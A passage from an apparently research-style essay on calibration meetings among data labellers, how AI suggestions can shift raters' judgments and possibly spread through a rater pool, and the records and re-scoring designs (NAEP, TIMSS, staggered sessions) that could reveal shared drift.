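Discussion did bring the labels closer to the expert's. Individual raters' average kappa with the expert ranged from 0.13 to 0.38 depending on the week, while the labels they agreed on with the consolidator ranged from 0.46 to 0.61. This fits the experiments in which discussion helped people settle disputed items. Some of the gain may have come from pooling, since a technique that only one rater had spotted could be added to the final list without much argument. If the expert could see the agreed labels while checking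 them, those labels may also have influenced the expert's judgment, as earlier marks influenced the examiners in Murphy's study.

The expert found 1,102 techniques that the team had missed, 706 that it had wrongly reported, and 193 passages that it had labeled with the wrong technique. The error rate was significantly lower in weeks three and four, and over the rest of the project as a whole, than in the first week, before any feedback. Bassi and colleagues acknowledge that they had no group without feedback, so practice may account for some of the improvement.

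The two most common kinds of error followed different patterns. Wrongly reported techniques came in bursts, mostly in weeks three and seven, and became less frequent after the expert discussed them. Bassi and colleagues take the quick recovery as a sign that the feedback worked. It may have, but an unusually bad week tends to be followed by a better one anyway. Missed techniques persisted throughout in both companies. Bassi and colleagues suspect the causes were overload and lapses of attention, which explaining a definition again won't fix.

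The missed techniques point to a weakness in any meeting that discusses only disagreements. When both raters overlook a technique, their labels match and nobody brings it up. In this project, a person had to relabel finished memes from scratch, including those that had caused no dispute, to find such omissions.

The expert was also an imperfect standard. The research team reviewed only a sample of the expert's labels, and only informally. The expert had also helped train the raters, so the raters may partly have learned one person's habits. Bassi and colleagues also propose a formula for timing the expert's visits to save money. It assumes every round of feedback lowers the error rate, but in their data the rate jumped at the seventh and eleventh reviews.

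Without an outside check, a project can cite agreement between raters as evidence of validity when its own procedure guarantees that agreement. In Wiese (2026), *Human-anchored longitudinal comparison of generative AI with a bias-calibrated LLM-as-judge*, three raters scored the correctness of 7,200 answers from three AI services over ten weeks. Before starting, they scored 20 answers together and refined their definitions until Krippendorff's alpha reached 0.67. If alpha fell below 0.67 in any later week, they were to meet, re-examine the answers they disagreed on, and agree on a single score for each. Wiese cites the average alpha of 0.74 as "supporting the validity of the primary outcome measure".

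Under that procedure, low agreement leads to a meeting, and the agreement reached there is then used as evidence of quality. The weekly figures run from 0.73 to 0.77. Either no week fell below the threshold, or the figures include scores that the raters had already reconciled. Wiese doesn't say how many meetings took place. If there were none, the figures accurately measure how well the raters agreed, but they don't show that the scores were right.

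This matters because the study was meant to detect changes in the AI services, and if all three raters had become stricter, the services would have seemed to get worse. One service stayed level, one improved, and one declined around the sixth week, which is some evidence against a general shift, since raters who had grown stricter about everything would have marked down all three. They could still have grown stricter about the kind of mistake that the third service made most often. The study could not test for this because the raters scored only new answers each week.

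Wiese has better evidence for the decline than the raters' agreement. Wiese also asked each service the same 20 policy-sensitive questions every week and classified the replies largely by automatically matching phrases such as "I cannot". The third service's consistency on them fell from 0.91 in week four to 0.75 in week seven. That measure doesn't depend on how the raters understood correctness, so something about the service probably did change.

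### What a single settled label loses

After both rounds of judging, Im and the second rater still disagreed on 80 verdicts across 62 of the 120 conversations. They met again and resolved all 80, although their procedure allowed them to leave a verdict unresolved. They also wrote another rule in that meeting, about customers who confirm a request and then hang up, and applied it to seven conversations. The finished reference set has one verdict for every question, and Im published the original verdicts alongside it.

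Few projects test whether a different pair of people would have settled disputes like those 80 in the same way. Cecil and Freedman (2026) did so in *Beyond Majority Vote*, for factual errors in chatbots' answers to medical questions. Raters and an AI model first checked the answers passage by passage. Cecil and Freedman then sent 834 passages, nearly all with conflicting verdicts, to adjudicators for a ruling. Some adjudicators were medical experts, and others were fact-checkers, who had to compare the passage with published sources. Most passages went to one adjudicator of each kind, but some went to two.

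Two medical experts gave the same ruling on 81% of the 114 passages they shared. They would have matched on about 80% by chance, because the experts found an error in most of what they read, so alpha was only 0.05. Two fact-checkers agreed on 67% of 203 passages, against about 62% by chance. If Cecil and Freedman had used a single adjudicator for these passages, as projects usually do, about one in five of the final labels would have depended on which expert got the passage, and about one in three on which fact-checker did. Both pairs would probably have agreed more often on ordinary passages, since these all showed some sign of trouble.

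The findings also depended on who adjudicated. Medical experts found an error in about 84% of the disputed passages, and fact-checkers in about 76%. A project that relied on either group alone would have published labels that showed neither this difference nor the experts' uncertainty. In 12% of their judgments, the experts said they would need to do more research.

Raters also missed errors when they were unanimous. At least two raters checked each of 1,741 passages that made a claim. They were unanimous on 1,339 and called only six of those wrong. The AI model reported errors in hundreds of passages that raters had accepted, and the adjudicators upheld most of the disputed reports. When measured against the raters' unanimous verdicts alone, 2% of the model's error reports counted as correct, but 90% did once Cecil and Freedman added the medical experts' rulings.

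The second figure is somewhat generous, because the AI model's reports helped determine which passages the experts saw. The adjudicators also used a broader idea of error than the raters, sometimes counting missing information or a bad citation. They read the raters' and the AI model's comments before finishing, and Cecil and Freedman warn that a persuasive but wrong comment could mislead them. But the comments can't fully explain the findings, because the medical experts gave a first opinion before reading any, and 35% of those opinions identified a major error.

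A settled label also hides how close the vote was. A comment that six out of ten raters call toxic gets the same label as one that all ten call toxic. Korn and Welty ran simulations based on real ratings of toxicity, offensiveness and chatbot safety to study how researchers should divide a fixed budget between more items and more raters per item. They tested whether another team repeating a comparison of two models would reach the same conclusion. Adding items was generally better when only the majority verdict mattered. When the range of opinion mattered, the usual one to five raters per item was often too few, and researchers often needed more than ten. With the right balance, about 1,000 ratings in total could be enough.

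This advice works only if raters judge separately, because people who have just settled a dispute in a calibration session are no longer independent. Losing the original spread of opinion does the most harm to descriptive labels, which are meant to record how people differ. Under a prescriptive rule, a six-to-four split may just mean that four people misread the rule.

### Pressure and self-interest in workplace meetings

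A verdict can also change because someone gives in. In September 2025, *The Guardian* quoted a rater at a Google contractor who said that in consensus meetings the more domineering person "bullied the other into changing their answers". This is one worker's account, and it doesn't show how often this happened or whether the changed answers were worse. A forceful colleague may have the better argument, as talkative members sometimes did in the crowd experiments. But a company that kept only the final answers would have two matching verdicts either way, and couldn't tell whether a rater had been persuaded or had just given in.

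The evidence is more systematic for meetings in which managers calibrate their staff's performance ratings. The parallel with data labelling is loose, because these ratings affect people's careers and each manager knows things about their own staff that the others don't, whereas raters in a labelling session can all read the same item. But in both kinds of meeting, people are expected to defend a judgment in front of others and then accept a common standard.

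Calibration meetings can change a lot of ratings. Demeré and colleagues (2019), in *The Role of Calibration Committees in Subjective Performance Evaluation Systems*, studied committees made up mostly of managers one level above the supervisors who gave the original ratings. According to *employee appraisals and the calibration process*, a Strategic Finance article about the study, the committees first agreed on what each rating level required and then reviewed every employee in the pool. They changed about one rating in four. That is too many to dismiss as minor cleanup, but the number of changes doesn't show whether the committees were correcting mistakes or overruling supervisors who knew the work better.

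Two field studies from 2019 came closer to testing quality by comparing ratings from before and after calibration with other measures of job performance. The calibrated ratings correlated more closely with those measures, were less lenient and depended less on which manager had given them. Managers reported that calibration gave them a clearer shared standard, more accountability and more information.

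Managers had discussed those same performance measures in the meetings, which the researchers concede is a serious weakness. If a manager sees an employee's sales figures and adjusts the rating to fit, the rating will correlate better with sales even if the manager's first impression was sounder. The researchers reply that companies generally want ratings to reflect such measures, that the ratings didn't follow them exactly, and that the ratings also changed in other ways.

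The first reply is reasonable but limited. The other changes are weaker evidence, because managers who had merely converged on a common habit would also differ less from one another, and specialists in performance appraisal have mostly stopped treating lower leniency as a sign of accuracy. A better standard was hard to find because the person who knows most about an employee's work is usually the manager whose rating is in question. Labelling projects can avoid this problem more easily by testing raters against an answer key, but a moderator who uses items from the key as examples in a session should test the raters afterwards on different ones.

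Managers also have reasons to keep information to themselves. Bol, Aguiar and Lill (2025), in *Calibration in the performance evaluation process*, combined company records with a survey covering 737 employees and 114 supervisors at one firm. They found evidence consistent with supervisors choosing strategically what to tell the committee, leaving it with less information. This is compatible with the reports from managers who felt better informed after calibrating, since people can learn from a meeting even when others leave out whatever would weaken somebody's case.

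Bol and colleagues also found that the committee changed fewer ratings from supervisors who could more easily avoid scrutiny or defend their ratings, and that these supervisors' staff ended up with higher ratings, even after the researchers allowed for the employees' performance. The study covers one company and can't rule out differences in performance that the records didn't capture.

Raters have less private information to withhold than supervisors do, but they can keep quiet about a doubt, and arguing is riskier for some of them than for others. A rater with a secure contract and a friendly team lead can keep arguing about a disputed item, but one who is paid by the task, or who could lose the work over a low agreement score, has good reason to concede early, even when the guidelines support their judgment.

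## Could AI influence spread from a few raters to the pool?

When a rater gives way to a colleague in a calibration meeting, the colleague's reading may have come from an AI. For such a reading to spread through the rater pool, four things would have to happen. First, AI outputs would have to change some raters' verdicts. Second, the change would have to last when those raters judge without the AI. Third, they would have to bring the changed reading to a calibration meeting. Fourth, colleagues who hadn't used the AI would have to adopt it, or someone would have to write it into the guidelines or the answer key.

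The evidence is weaker for the later steps, and nobody appears to have published a study that follows a change among raters through all four.

| Step | Best evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| AI changes raters' verdicts | Randomised experiments with raters labelling real material | Strong |
| The change lasts without the AI | Randomised experiments on simple visual tasks | Moderate |
| AI-exposed raters bring it to a session | One experiment on a social issue, with a scripted partner | Weak |
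| Colleagues adopt it | Experiments in which people saw others' answers or moves but didn't talk | Weak |
| It enters the guidelines | One labelling project, with no AI-free comparison | Weak |

### Verdicts given with AI suggestions

In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) tested what happens when raters can see a language model's suggested labels. They registered their hypotheses in advance, recruited 410 online raters and collected more than 7,000 annotations. In the main part of the experiment, raters labeled 200 excerpts from conversations in which New Yorkers discussed COVID-19 and vaccination, choosing from 20 labels such as mistrust of the vaccine or wanting to get back to normal. Five raters judged each excerpt, and a label counted if at least three chose it.

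One group saw no suggestions, and the others saw labels that GPT-4 had proposed, in one of three formats: a list headed "Suggested tags", the same list with a note that it came from AI, or labels already highlighted in the answer form. Raters could ignore the suggestions in every format.

| | No suggestions | GPT-4's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's labels that at least three of five raters also chose | 40% | 81–87% |
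| GPT-4's labels that all five raters also chose | 8% | 28–38% |
| GPT-4's score, with the raters' labels as the standard | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Excerpts labelled "basing decisions on data" | 4 | 19 |

The ranges cover the three formats, and the last two rows compare the unassisted group with raters who saw the plain list. The score is F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a model misses labels or adds wrong ones. GPT-4's labels were the same in both columns, so its score rose only because the raters had moved towards its answers. A developer who scored GPT-4 against the assisted labels would have thought it much better than one who used the unassisted labels. Llama 3.1, a model from Meta, gained just as much, rising from 0.44 to 0.79 when scored against labels from raters who had seen its suggestions.

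The suggestions also changed how common different motives for vaccination appeared to be among New Yorkers. "Basing decisions on data" was the least common personal motive in the labels made without suggestions, but it tied for second place in those made with them. A health department could have planned a different campaign because of that change.

Raters who saw suggestions reported more confidence in their answers and a better understanding of the task. They weren't faster, although they also had to answer an extra question about the suggestions. They didn't fail simple comprehension checks significantly more often, so inattention probably doesn't explain the result. Their confidence matters because people in the discussion experiments often followed whoever sounded most sure.

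The experiment doesn't show that the assisted labels were worse. Unassisted raters often disagreed about these excerpts, and GPT-4 may have spotted themes that they missed. GPT-4 and Llama also agreed with each other more (0.62) than either agreed with the unassisted raters. Both models may have interpreted the labels better than those raters did, or misinterpreted them in the same way.

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 online raters check greenhouse-gas figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. The researchers knew the correct answers and had written the suggestions themselves, with planted errors. Raters caught 82% of the spelling errors, such as swapped digits, and about 77% of the figures from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of the figures that didn't fit the written definitions.

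An AI's mistakes about definitions are the most likely to matter in a calibration session. But every rater in this experiment saw AI suggestions, so it is unclear how many of these mistakes they would have made on their own. The definitions were hard. Only 21% of raters correctly judged one table where the suggestion was right but seeing why took specialist knowledge.

People with a favourable view of AI missed more errors than sceptics did, and a bonus for the most accurate raters made no meaningful difference. It seems plausible that the same people are also the most likely to use AI on the job. If so, the raters in a pool who are exposed to AI will tend to be those who check its output least.

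Asking several AIs is only a partial safeguard. In Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), *More Isn't Always Better*, people who consulted a small panel of AIs were more accurate than those who consulted one, but they relied too heavily on panels whose members strongly agreed. A single dissenting AI reduced the pressure to conform.

### Judgment after the AI is gone

If suggestions influence raters only while they are visible, raters' blind verdicts at the start of a session are still their own. Vicente and Matute (2023) tested this in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*. Participants looked at images of dark and light cells and decided whether a made-up disease was present. The correct answer depended only on which colour was more common. In one experiment, half of the 199 participants had help from a supposed AI for the first 60 images. It was right about 50 of them and always wrong about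 the ten with one particular 40/60 mix of colours. Everyone then judged another 25 images alone.

People using the AI misjudged 35% of the images that it always got wrong. After the AI was removed, they still misjudged 18% of such images, compared with 5% among people who had never had it. In a further experiment, the error rate fell only from 37% to 33% after the AI was removed. Practicing without the AI first did not protect people, who misjudged 7% of these images on their own and then 37% once they had the AI.

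Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, found a similar effect while people were still working with an AI. Participants judged whether a set of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy on average, and recorded a verdict before seeing the AI's answer. The AI called about 65% of the sets sad, though only half were. The share of participants' initial verdicts that were "sad" rose from 49.9% before they worked with the AI to 61.4% in the last block of trials. They couldn't have copied answers they hadn't seen, so they must have picked up the AI's general tendency to answer "sad".

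Participants may not have noticed the AI's influence. In a second task, estimating the direction of moving dots, they thought a biased algorithm had influenced them less than an accurate one, although the two had influenced them equally. A rater who similarly underestimated an AI's influence could sincerely present the AI's judgment as their own.

Warnings about AI error seem to help a little. In Vicente and Matute (2026), *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, people who had used the AI without a warning later misjudged 24% of the critical images on their own, compared with 15% of those who had read a warning and 6% of those who had never used the AI. The warned group didn't differ significantly from either of the other groups, although an earlier experiment in the series found a clearer benefit.

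Vicente and Matute tested people immediately after removing the AI, so their results can't show whether the effect would last until a meeting the following week. They cite one real-world case study, by Kwong and colleagues, in which clinicians unintentionally changed how they made decisions after repeatedly seeing a model's predictions. For raters who use an AI every day, the effect may not need to last long, because they would pick up the shift again between meetings, like the three raters in the averaging model who kept returning to the same position.

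### What AI-exposed people do in a discussion

A rater may bring a changed judgment into a meeting without defending it there. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026), 83 people discussed whether economic growth helps the environment, first with a chatbot and then with a person. The chatbot always disagreed with the participant, always agreed, or gave arguments on both sides.

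Of the participants whose chatbot disagreed with them, 59% changed their stated position after talking to it, compared with 31% of those whose balanced chatbot presented both sides. The chatbot also affected how people talked to the human partner afterwards. Participants whose chatbot had always agreed with them expressed agreement in 49% of their exchanges with the partner, compared with 39% after the balanced chatbot and 31% after the disagreeing one. The partner always took the opposite side, so participants who had talked to the agreeing chatbot were the most willing to concede points, at least in words.

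This makes it less certain that AI-exposed raters would win over a meeting. Someone whose chatbot has just agreed with their interpretation may feel surer of it, as Schroeder and colleagues' raters did, but still be too agreeable to argue for it. The partner also worked for the researchers and followed a script, disagreeing at first and then moving towards consensus. The experiment therefore couldn't show whether an ordinary colleague would have adopted the participant's view.

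### What colleagues take up

Part of Glickman and Sharot's experiment with faces comes closer to testing this. They varied both where the answers shown to participants came from and where participants thought they came from.

| Real source of the answers | What participants believed | Changed their verdict when the source disagreed | Rise in blind "sad" verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | AI | 33% | 6.4 points |
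| AI | Another person | 17% | 3.9 points |
| People | AI | 32% | 2.5 points |
| People | People | 11% | 0.9 points (not significant) |

The second row resembles a rater who passes on an AI's reading without mentioning the AI. Participants deferred to this source less than to one openly labeled as AI, but their own judgment still shifted more than half as much. The test favored a large shift, though, because participants saw the AI's full bias over hundreds of trials. A rater would probably pass on a weaker version, since Vicente and Matute's participants repeated only some of the AI's errors once they worked without it.

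The participants in the last row saw answers from people who had called only about 55% of the sets sad, so there was little leaning to pick up. The row is therefore weak evidence that people don't pass leanings on to each other. Showing participants the answers of people who had already worked with the biased AI would have been more informative.

Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries*, followed a strategy learned from machines through several generations of people. Their 1,155 participants played a game in which each move gained or lost points. The best strategy was to accept early losses to reach much larger rewards, which people rarely discovered on their own. The researchers set up 30 populations of five generations each and included three trained machine players in the first generation of half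 the populations. Each player in later generations saw the average scores of five players from the previous generation and chose one to learn from.

In 9 of the 15 populations that started with machines, people were still learning the strategy in the last generation, long after the machines had gone. In the other 6, it died out earlier. Only 1 of the 15 all-human populations found it. People can therefore pass on something they learned from a machine to others who never met one.

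But the strategy that spread was better, and players could see that it scored higher. Nine in ten of the first learners chose a machine as their teacher. When Brinkmann and colleagues simulated learners who copied someone at random, adding machines no longer helped the strategy spread. Raters in a calibration session usually can't see which of two readings is better. If their manager shows them accuracy on a sound answer key, they have some basis for choosing. If they see only how often each person agrees with the others, they will learn to copy the majority, which would work against a reading held by three people in twenty.

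A larger group of AI users could have more effect. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) describes a simulated social network in which 60% of users communicate through an AI with a slight leaning. The average opinion eventually moved by up to 8.9 times the AI's one-off effect, and moved furthest when users were only weakly attached to their original views. This result follows from the model's rules for how people influence one another, so it doesn't show whether raters would behave that way, and 60% is far more than "a few".

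Studies of groups that take advice from AI are more encouraging. *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment on an algorithm for child-protection workers, suggests that deciding in teams may have contributed to the tool's success. It cites earlier findings that, with AI support, groups make better and fairer decisions than individuals. But the experiment included no individual decisions for comparison. Also, a team that knows it is weighing an algorithm's advice can discount it, which is harder when the team hears that advice as a colleague's opinion.

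The design in *One AI Signal, Many Human Judgments* (2026) could separate some of these influences. In each of 480 groups, eleven people judge the same news item in turn, recording an initial judgment before seeing the earlier answers. In some groups, everyone also gets an AI's rating of the item's credibility; in the others, nobody does. To test whether the AI's influence spreads from a few raters, researchers would have to give the rating to only two or three of the eleven and observe the others' judgments.

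### A shortcut through the guidelines

An AI's influence probably weakens as it passes from person to person, but not once it is written into the guidelines. It can also enter the guidelines without first changing anyone's judgment, because the people who write them can consult an AI themselves.

The language-learning company Duolingo openly used AI to help write its labeling guidelines. *WhoSaidIt* (Gao, Monroe and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company revised labels on short texts in many languages. The labels recorded whether the speaker was, for example, female, an adult or a vegetarian. The original guidelines were vague, so the team gave GPT-4o up to 50 positive and 50 negative examples per language and asked it to find recurring patterns in the labels. Language experts reviewed its suggestions and combined them into new guidelines, and one trained rater per language relabelled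 a sample of the texts.

Some labels changed a lot. The old and new labels for whether the speaker was male or female agreed almost perfectly in Japanese and Italian (kappas above 0.9) but hardly at all in English and Chinese (below 0.1). In the new labels, "This is a vegetarian restaurant" no longer counted as evidence that the speaker was vegetarian.

That last change looks like a correction, and the new guidelines may well be better overall. GPT-4o's contribution can't be isolated, because no second team of experts revised the same guidelines without it. The low kappas also overstate the change across the whole collection, because the team deliberately chose many texts on which the model disagreed with the old labels.

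Gao and colleagues knew of Schroeder and colleagues' findings and had the raters judge each text before anyone considered the model's output. This kept the model from directly influencing individual verdicts, but it had helped shape the rules the raters applied. The model also influenced which labels were reviewed, because a senior expert made the final decision in selected cases where the model and the rater disagreed. A mistake they shared was less likely to be caught, like the persuasion techniques that both raters overlooked in the meme project.

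### Learning, correction and shared tools

The evidence so far doesn't show whether the spread would do any harm. If an AI's reading is right, raters who pick it up from each other are learning. Glickman and Sharot found that working with an accurate algorithm reduced people's own errors on the moving dots from 15.0 to 13.5 points, again in judgments they gave before seeing its answer. Brinkmann and colleagues' players earned more points for the same reason. Models have also improved greatly since Schroeder and colleagues used a late-2023 version of GPT-4, so a current model's suggestions are probably right more often.

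This is a good reason not to treat every AI-induced change as damage. It is less convincing for labels meant to record what people think, because even a well-informed AI can't stand in for the users whose taste a company wants to know. It also becomes circular when the raters are judging AI, because if they have adopted a model's own reading as their standard, its answers will look good whether or not they are.

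Unexposed raters, who will usually be in the majority at first, may also correct their AI-exposed colleagues by pointing to the rule in a meeting. In the crowd experiments, workers who argued about rule-based labels mostly moved towards the right answer. The AI's errors in Vicente and Matute's images should be especially easy to correct, since a colleague could point out which colour was more common.

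Correction is less likely when the rule is vague or the mistake is hard to see. An AI-exposed rater may arrive with a fluent justification that the AI supplied, and unexposed raters may have no better argument if they find the definitions as hard as Beck and colleagues' raters did. Nobody seems to have tested which side tends to win in these meetings.

The best evidence that AI influence may not spread comes from forecasting. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) studied Metaculus, a website where people predict events, using 179 questions that were open before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. The community's forecasts moved towards later AI models' forecasts, but Spiro found no significant AI influence after accounting for both moving towards the truth.

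This is weak evidence of no effect. Spiro calculated that the study had only about a 23% chance of detecting an influence of the size it estimated. The "after" forecasts could date from as early as February 2023, when few forecasters may have been using ChatGPT, and the comparison used models released later. Metaculus forecasters were also much more accurate than those models, so they had little reason to defer to the models. The site's published forecast is a kind of median, so a few AI-influenced members would barely move it. A calibration session lacks this protection if two or three persuasive people can change the rule for everyone.

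Another objection is that meetings may hardly matter because most raters already use AI. Spiro found that the forecasting errors of three models from different companies had an average correlation of 0.77. By the formula for dependent judges, the three count as about 1.2 independent models. Raters who each chose a different chatbot could therefore drift the same way without speaking to one another. Schroeder and colleagues' raters worked separately, and the AI suggestions still made their labels more alike.

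The spread of AI influence from a few raters to the rest is a concern mainly while AI use in the pool is uneven, which may happen when an employer bans AI and some people use it anyway. If 17 of 20 raters already share an AI's reading, a meeting can bring only the other three around to it. That would remove the only visible disagreement in the pool, but cancelling the meetings would not change how the 17 judge.

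## Records and comparisons that can reveal a shared shift

Comparing raters with one another won't expose a mistaken reading that most of them share. An organisation has to compare their verdicts with ones the shift hasn't affected, such as the raters' own earlier verdicts or those of people who missed the meeting. Both comparisons need records that were started before the meeting, because nobody can reconstruct a blind verdict afterwards.

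### What to record around a session

The most useful record is each rater's individual verdicts from before and after the session. Raters judge the same items alone both times, and the organisation keeps both sets of verdicts instead of replacing them with the agreed label. Comparing the two sets shows who changed their mind. Adding a few new items to the second round shows whether raters apply the agreed reading to cases nobody discussed. The Salesforce study had only the first round.

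A second person's check has to be blind too, as Murphy's study of re-marked scripts showed. Baird, Hayes and colleagues (2013), in *Marker effects and examination reliability*, analysed two checks on examiners in England. In one, supervisors could see the examiner's mark when they re-marked an answer. In the other, examiners unknowingly marked answers that the chief examiner had already marked. Only the second check gave independent marks, but its answers were too few and not random enough to support general conclusions. Hiding the items also avoids the extra care that the student observers of the 1970s took when they knew about a check, so it is best to collect blind verdicts from a rater's ordinary queue.

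The organisation also needs notes on who attended, who argued for which reading, and what reasons they gave. If three raters were stricter than everyone else before the meeting and seven colleagues agreed with them afterwards, these notes would help show whether the three had pointed to a rule or simply insisted. One line per disputed item is enough. Raters will probably say less if the notes feed into their performance reviews, so it makes sense to keep the notes out of those reviews.

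AI use is harder to record accurately. It is better to ask raters which tool they used, when and for what than whether it influenced them, because Glickman and Sharot's participants underestimated a biased algorithm's influence. On a project that bans AI, a rater could lose the job for answering truthfully. An anonymous survey would remove that risk but couldn't link AI use to verdicts. It would be better to mark each rater's answers and verdicts with the same code, one that managers can't trace to a name.

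Finally, a log should record every change to the guidelines, with its date, the reason for it, the items that prompted it and any part AI played in drafting it. Staff at the US National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which tests samples of schoolchildren, keep a similar log. They add any change made during training or scoring to the history of the test question, share it with other scoring teams, and review it before the next round. With a log, a manager can tell a rise in flagging that followed a new policy from one that followed no recorded decision.

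### Re-scoring earlier years' answers

People who run school assessments that track progress over time have a strong reason to look for shared drift. If scorers become stricter between one test and the next, pupils will seem to have got worse.

*NAEP Item Scoring Process*, described in 2005 by the National Center for Education Statistics (NCES), the agency responsible for NAEP, had scorers mark answers from earlier years alongside current ones. They had to match the old scores well enough both before starting on new answers and throughout scoring. Staff also monitored the average score on the old answers, which shows whether scorers have become stricter or more lenient. The two scorings can be years apart. NCES's *Score Range and Percentage of Exact Agreement for the Constructed-Response Items* covers nine-year-olds' reading answers from 2012 that scorers marked again in 2020.

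Scorers will never match the old scores perfectly, because even people working in the same year disagree. NCES therefore uses the earlier scorers' agreement with one another as a baseline. Current scorers' agreement with the old scores should be within 8% of that baseline on questions with two or three possible scores, and within 10% on more complex questions.

NCES's *t statistics* explains an older NAEP rule for detecting changes in the average score. Staff divided the difference between the old and new averages by its standard error, roughly the difference that chance alone would typically produce. If the result was below −1.5 or above 1.5, scoring stopped until the trainer and supervisor had a plan, which usually meant discussing answers with the scorers or retraining them. NAEP thus used discussion to correct drift, but staff used the old scores to decide when a discussion was necessary.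 The rule was cautious, and with large samples it stopped scoring in about 15% of comparisons where nothing had changed.

TIMSS, an international study of mathematics and science, uses a similar method. For each question repeated from the previous round, each country's scorers re-score 200 of the earlier answers (Bookbinder, Tyack and colleagues, 2024, *Automated and Human Scoring in TIMSS*). Everyone who scores those questions takes part, and the scoring guides stay the same. Agreement with the earlier scores is usually high, averaging 97% for the younger pupils' mathematics in *TIMSS 2019 Trend Scoring Reliability for Human Scored Items* (TIMSS & PIRLS International Study Center). But an average can hide low agreement on individual questions. In figures from PIRLS (2023), a related study of reading, Australian scorers matched the earlier scores 93% of the time on average, but only 69% on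 their worst question.

Percentages like these ignore direction, as the accuracy measure in the examiner trials did, which is why NAEP's check on the average matters.

Comparing agreement levels would not reveal a shared shift. PISA, the OECD's test of 15-year-olds, had four people in each country score the same set of answers in 2012. The OECD's *Coding Reliability Studies* (2014) compared the disagreement among these scorers to the disagreement among scorers in 2009, and found a significant change on only 3 of the 41 questions used in both years.

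Re-scoring can help preserve an old mistake because it uses the earlier scores as the standard. It also can't show which meeting or person led to a change unless someone kept the other records.

### The choice of old items

A poor choice of old items can make a stable group seem to have drifted, or hide real drift. The first column below uses figures from McClellan, Donoghue and Gladkova (2023), in *Properties of Three Statistics Used to Monitor the Quality of Constructed-Response Scoring*; the second is made up. In both, the original scorers gave credit to 80% of all answers. Staff then choose a sample for re-scoring in which only half the answers originally got credit, perhaps to include enough of those that didn't.

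| Answers that the later scorers credit | Same standard | Stricter standard |
|---|---|---|
| Of those credited the first time | 90% | 75% |
| Of those refused the first time | 40% | 25% |
| Of all answers (originally 80%) | 80% | 65% |
| Of the half-and-half sample (originally 50%) | 65% | 50% |

In the first column, the scorers seem to have become more lenient, although their standards haven't changed. Borderline answers can be scored differently on a second reading, and the sample contains too many that were first scored against the pupil. In the second column, the scorers have become much stricter, but the sample shows no change.

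Labelling teams can easily make this mistake, because the items that seem most worth rechecking are often those that somebody flagged or disputed. A random sample of old items avoids it. *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift* (Donoghue and Sgammato, 2025) tested another solution, which compares the later scores with second scores that other people gave during the original scoring. In the example, staff would check whether later scorers still credit 90% of one group and 40% of the other. In simulations, this method kept false alarms low no matter how the researchers chose the sample. But it works only if the organisation collected two independent verdicts on each item from the start.

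### Testing the same raters again

Re-scoring usually compares one group of people with another, but asking the same people to repeat their own work shows whether individuals have changed. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2025) had 16 online raters label 50 texts for each of four tasks, including spotting offensive language, and repeat the work two weeks later. The raters gave the same label only 74% of the time. The researchers had chosen texts that earlier raters disagreed about, so labels on ordinary material are probably more stable.

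This method can detect a change even if everyone has changed together. Abercrombie and colleagues suggest that when raters agree with one another but not with their own earlier judgments, the cause may be a systematic error or a change in values, for example after a movement such as #MeToo. About 9% of their items fit this pattern. However, their experiments did not confirm that sorting items this way identifies the causes of disagreement. Self-agreement also doesn't show the direction of a change or reveal a shift that happened before the first round.

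Health services use a related check, in which staff rate written cases and compare their ratings with an expert standard. In *Training and Maintaining System-Wide Reliability in Outcome Management*, Barwick, Urajnik and Moore (2012) followed 315 people in Ontario who rate how well children with mental-health problems are functioning. The average correlation between their ratings of behaviour towards others and the expert standard was 0.953 after training, 0.885 a year later and 0.945 after three years.

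The dip may reflect drift, but the follow-up tests seem to have used different cases, which could have been harder. By the third year, 122 of the 315 had dropped out, so the recovery may partly reflect who stayed. The check is also poor at detecting shared drift because, as with Benton's method, a correlation barely changes when strictness shifts uniformly.

### A staggered session

An organisation can separate the effect of a calibration session from the effects of practice, events in the news or a new AI tool by delaying the session for some raters. A before-and-after comparison alone can't do this. For example, 40 raters could judge the same 50 items blind. A random 20 would then attend a session, and all 40 would judge the items again before the other 20 had theirs.

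| Share of items flagged | First round | Second round | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 raters who attended | 30% | 38% | +8 points |
| 20 raters who waited | 30% | 31% | +1 point |

The waiting raters' change is an estimate of how much the attenders would have changed without a session. Subtracting it from the attenders' change gives an estimated session effect of 7 points.

A change of that size in one rater would be weak evidence that the session had an effect. If a quarter of a rater's 50 verdicts change at random, as they did in Abercrombie and colleagues' experiment, that rater's flagging rate will typically move by about 7 points even without a session (√12.5, or about 3.5 items out of 50). With 20 raters in each half, most of this noise cancels out and the typical error in the estimated effect falls to about 2.2 points, so an effect of 7 points is probably real.

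That calculation assumes each rater changes independently, but one persuasive speaker could change everyone's judgments. If all 20 raters attend the same meeting, the result may apply only to that meeting. Splitting them into four meetings of five would show how much the effect varies between meetings.

The organisation could also use small sessions to test whether AI influence spreads between raters, which is the main gap in the evidence on AI influence. It would place AI-exposed raters in a random half of the sessions and record the AI's verdicts on the items. If unexposed raters moved further towards the AI's verdicts in those sessions than in the others, they probably picked up the change from their colleagues.

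The 7 points don't show whether the attenders now judge better. Finding out would require a panel that took no part in the session to judge the same 50 items. If most of the attenders' extra flags fall on items the panel also flags, the session probably corrected a mistake. It isn't enough for the panel and the attenders to flag the same number of items, as Wildman's experiment with slides showed.

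Waiting raters may also hear about the session from colleagues. If that caused their one-point rise, the session's real effect was 8 points, and more talk between the groups would have lowered the estimate further. Holding the second round the next day and asking the waiting raters what they had heard would reduce the problem.

The design also cannot reveal a shift that both halves already shared at the start. If all 40 raters had become stricter over the past year, and their flagging rate on these items had risen from 24% to 30%, both halves would start at 30%.

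### Frozen verdicts and a separate team

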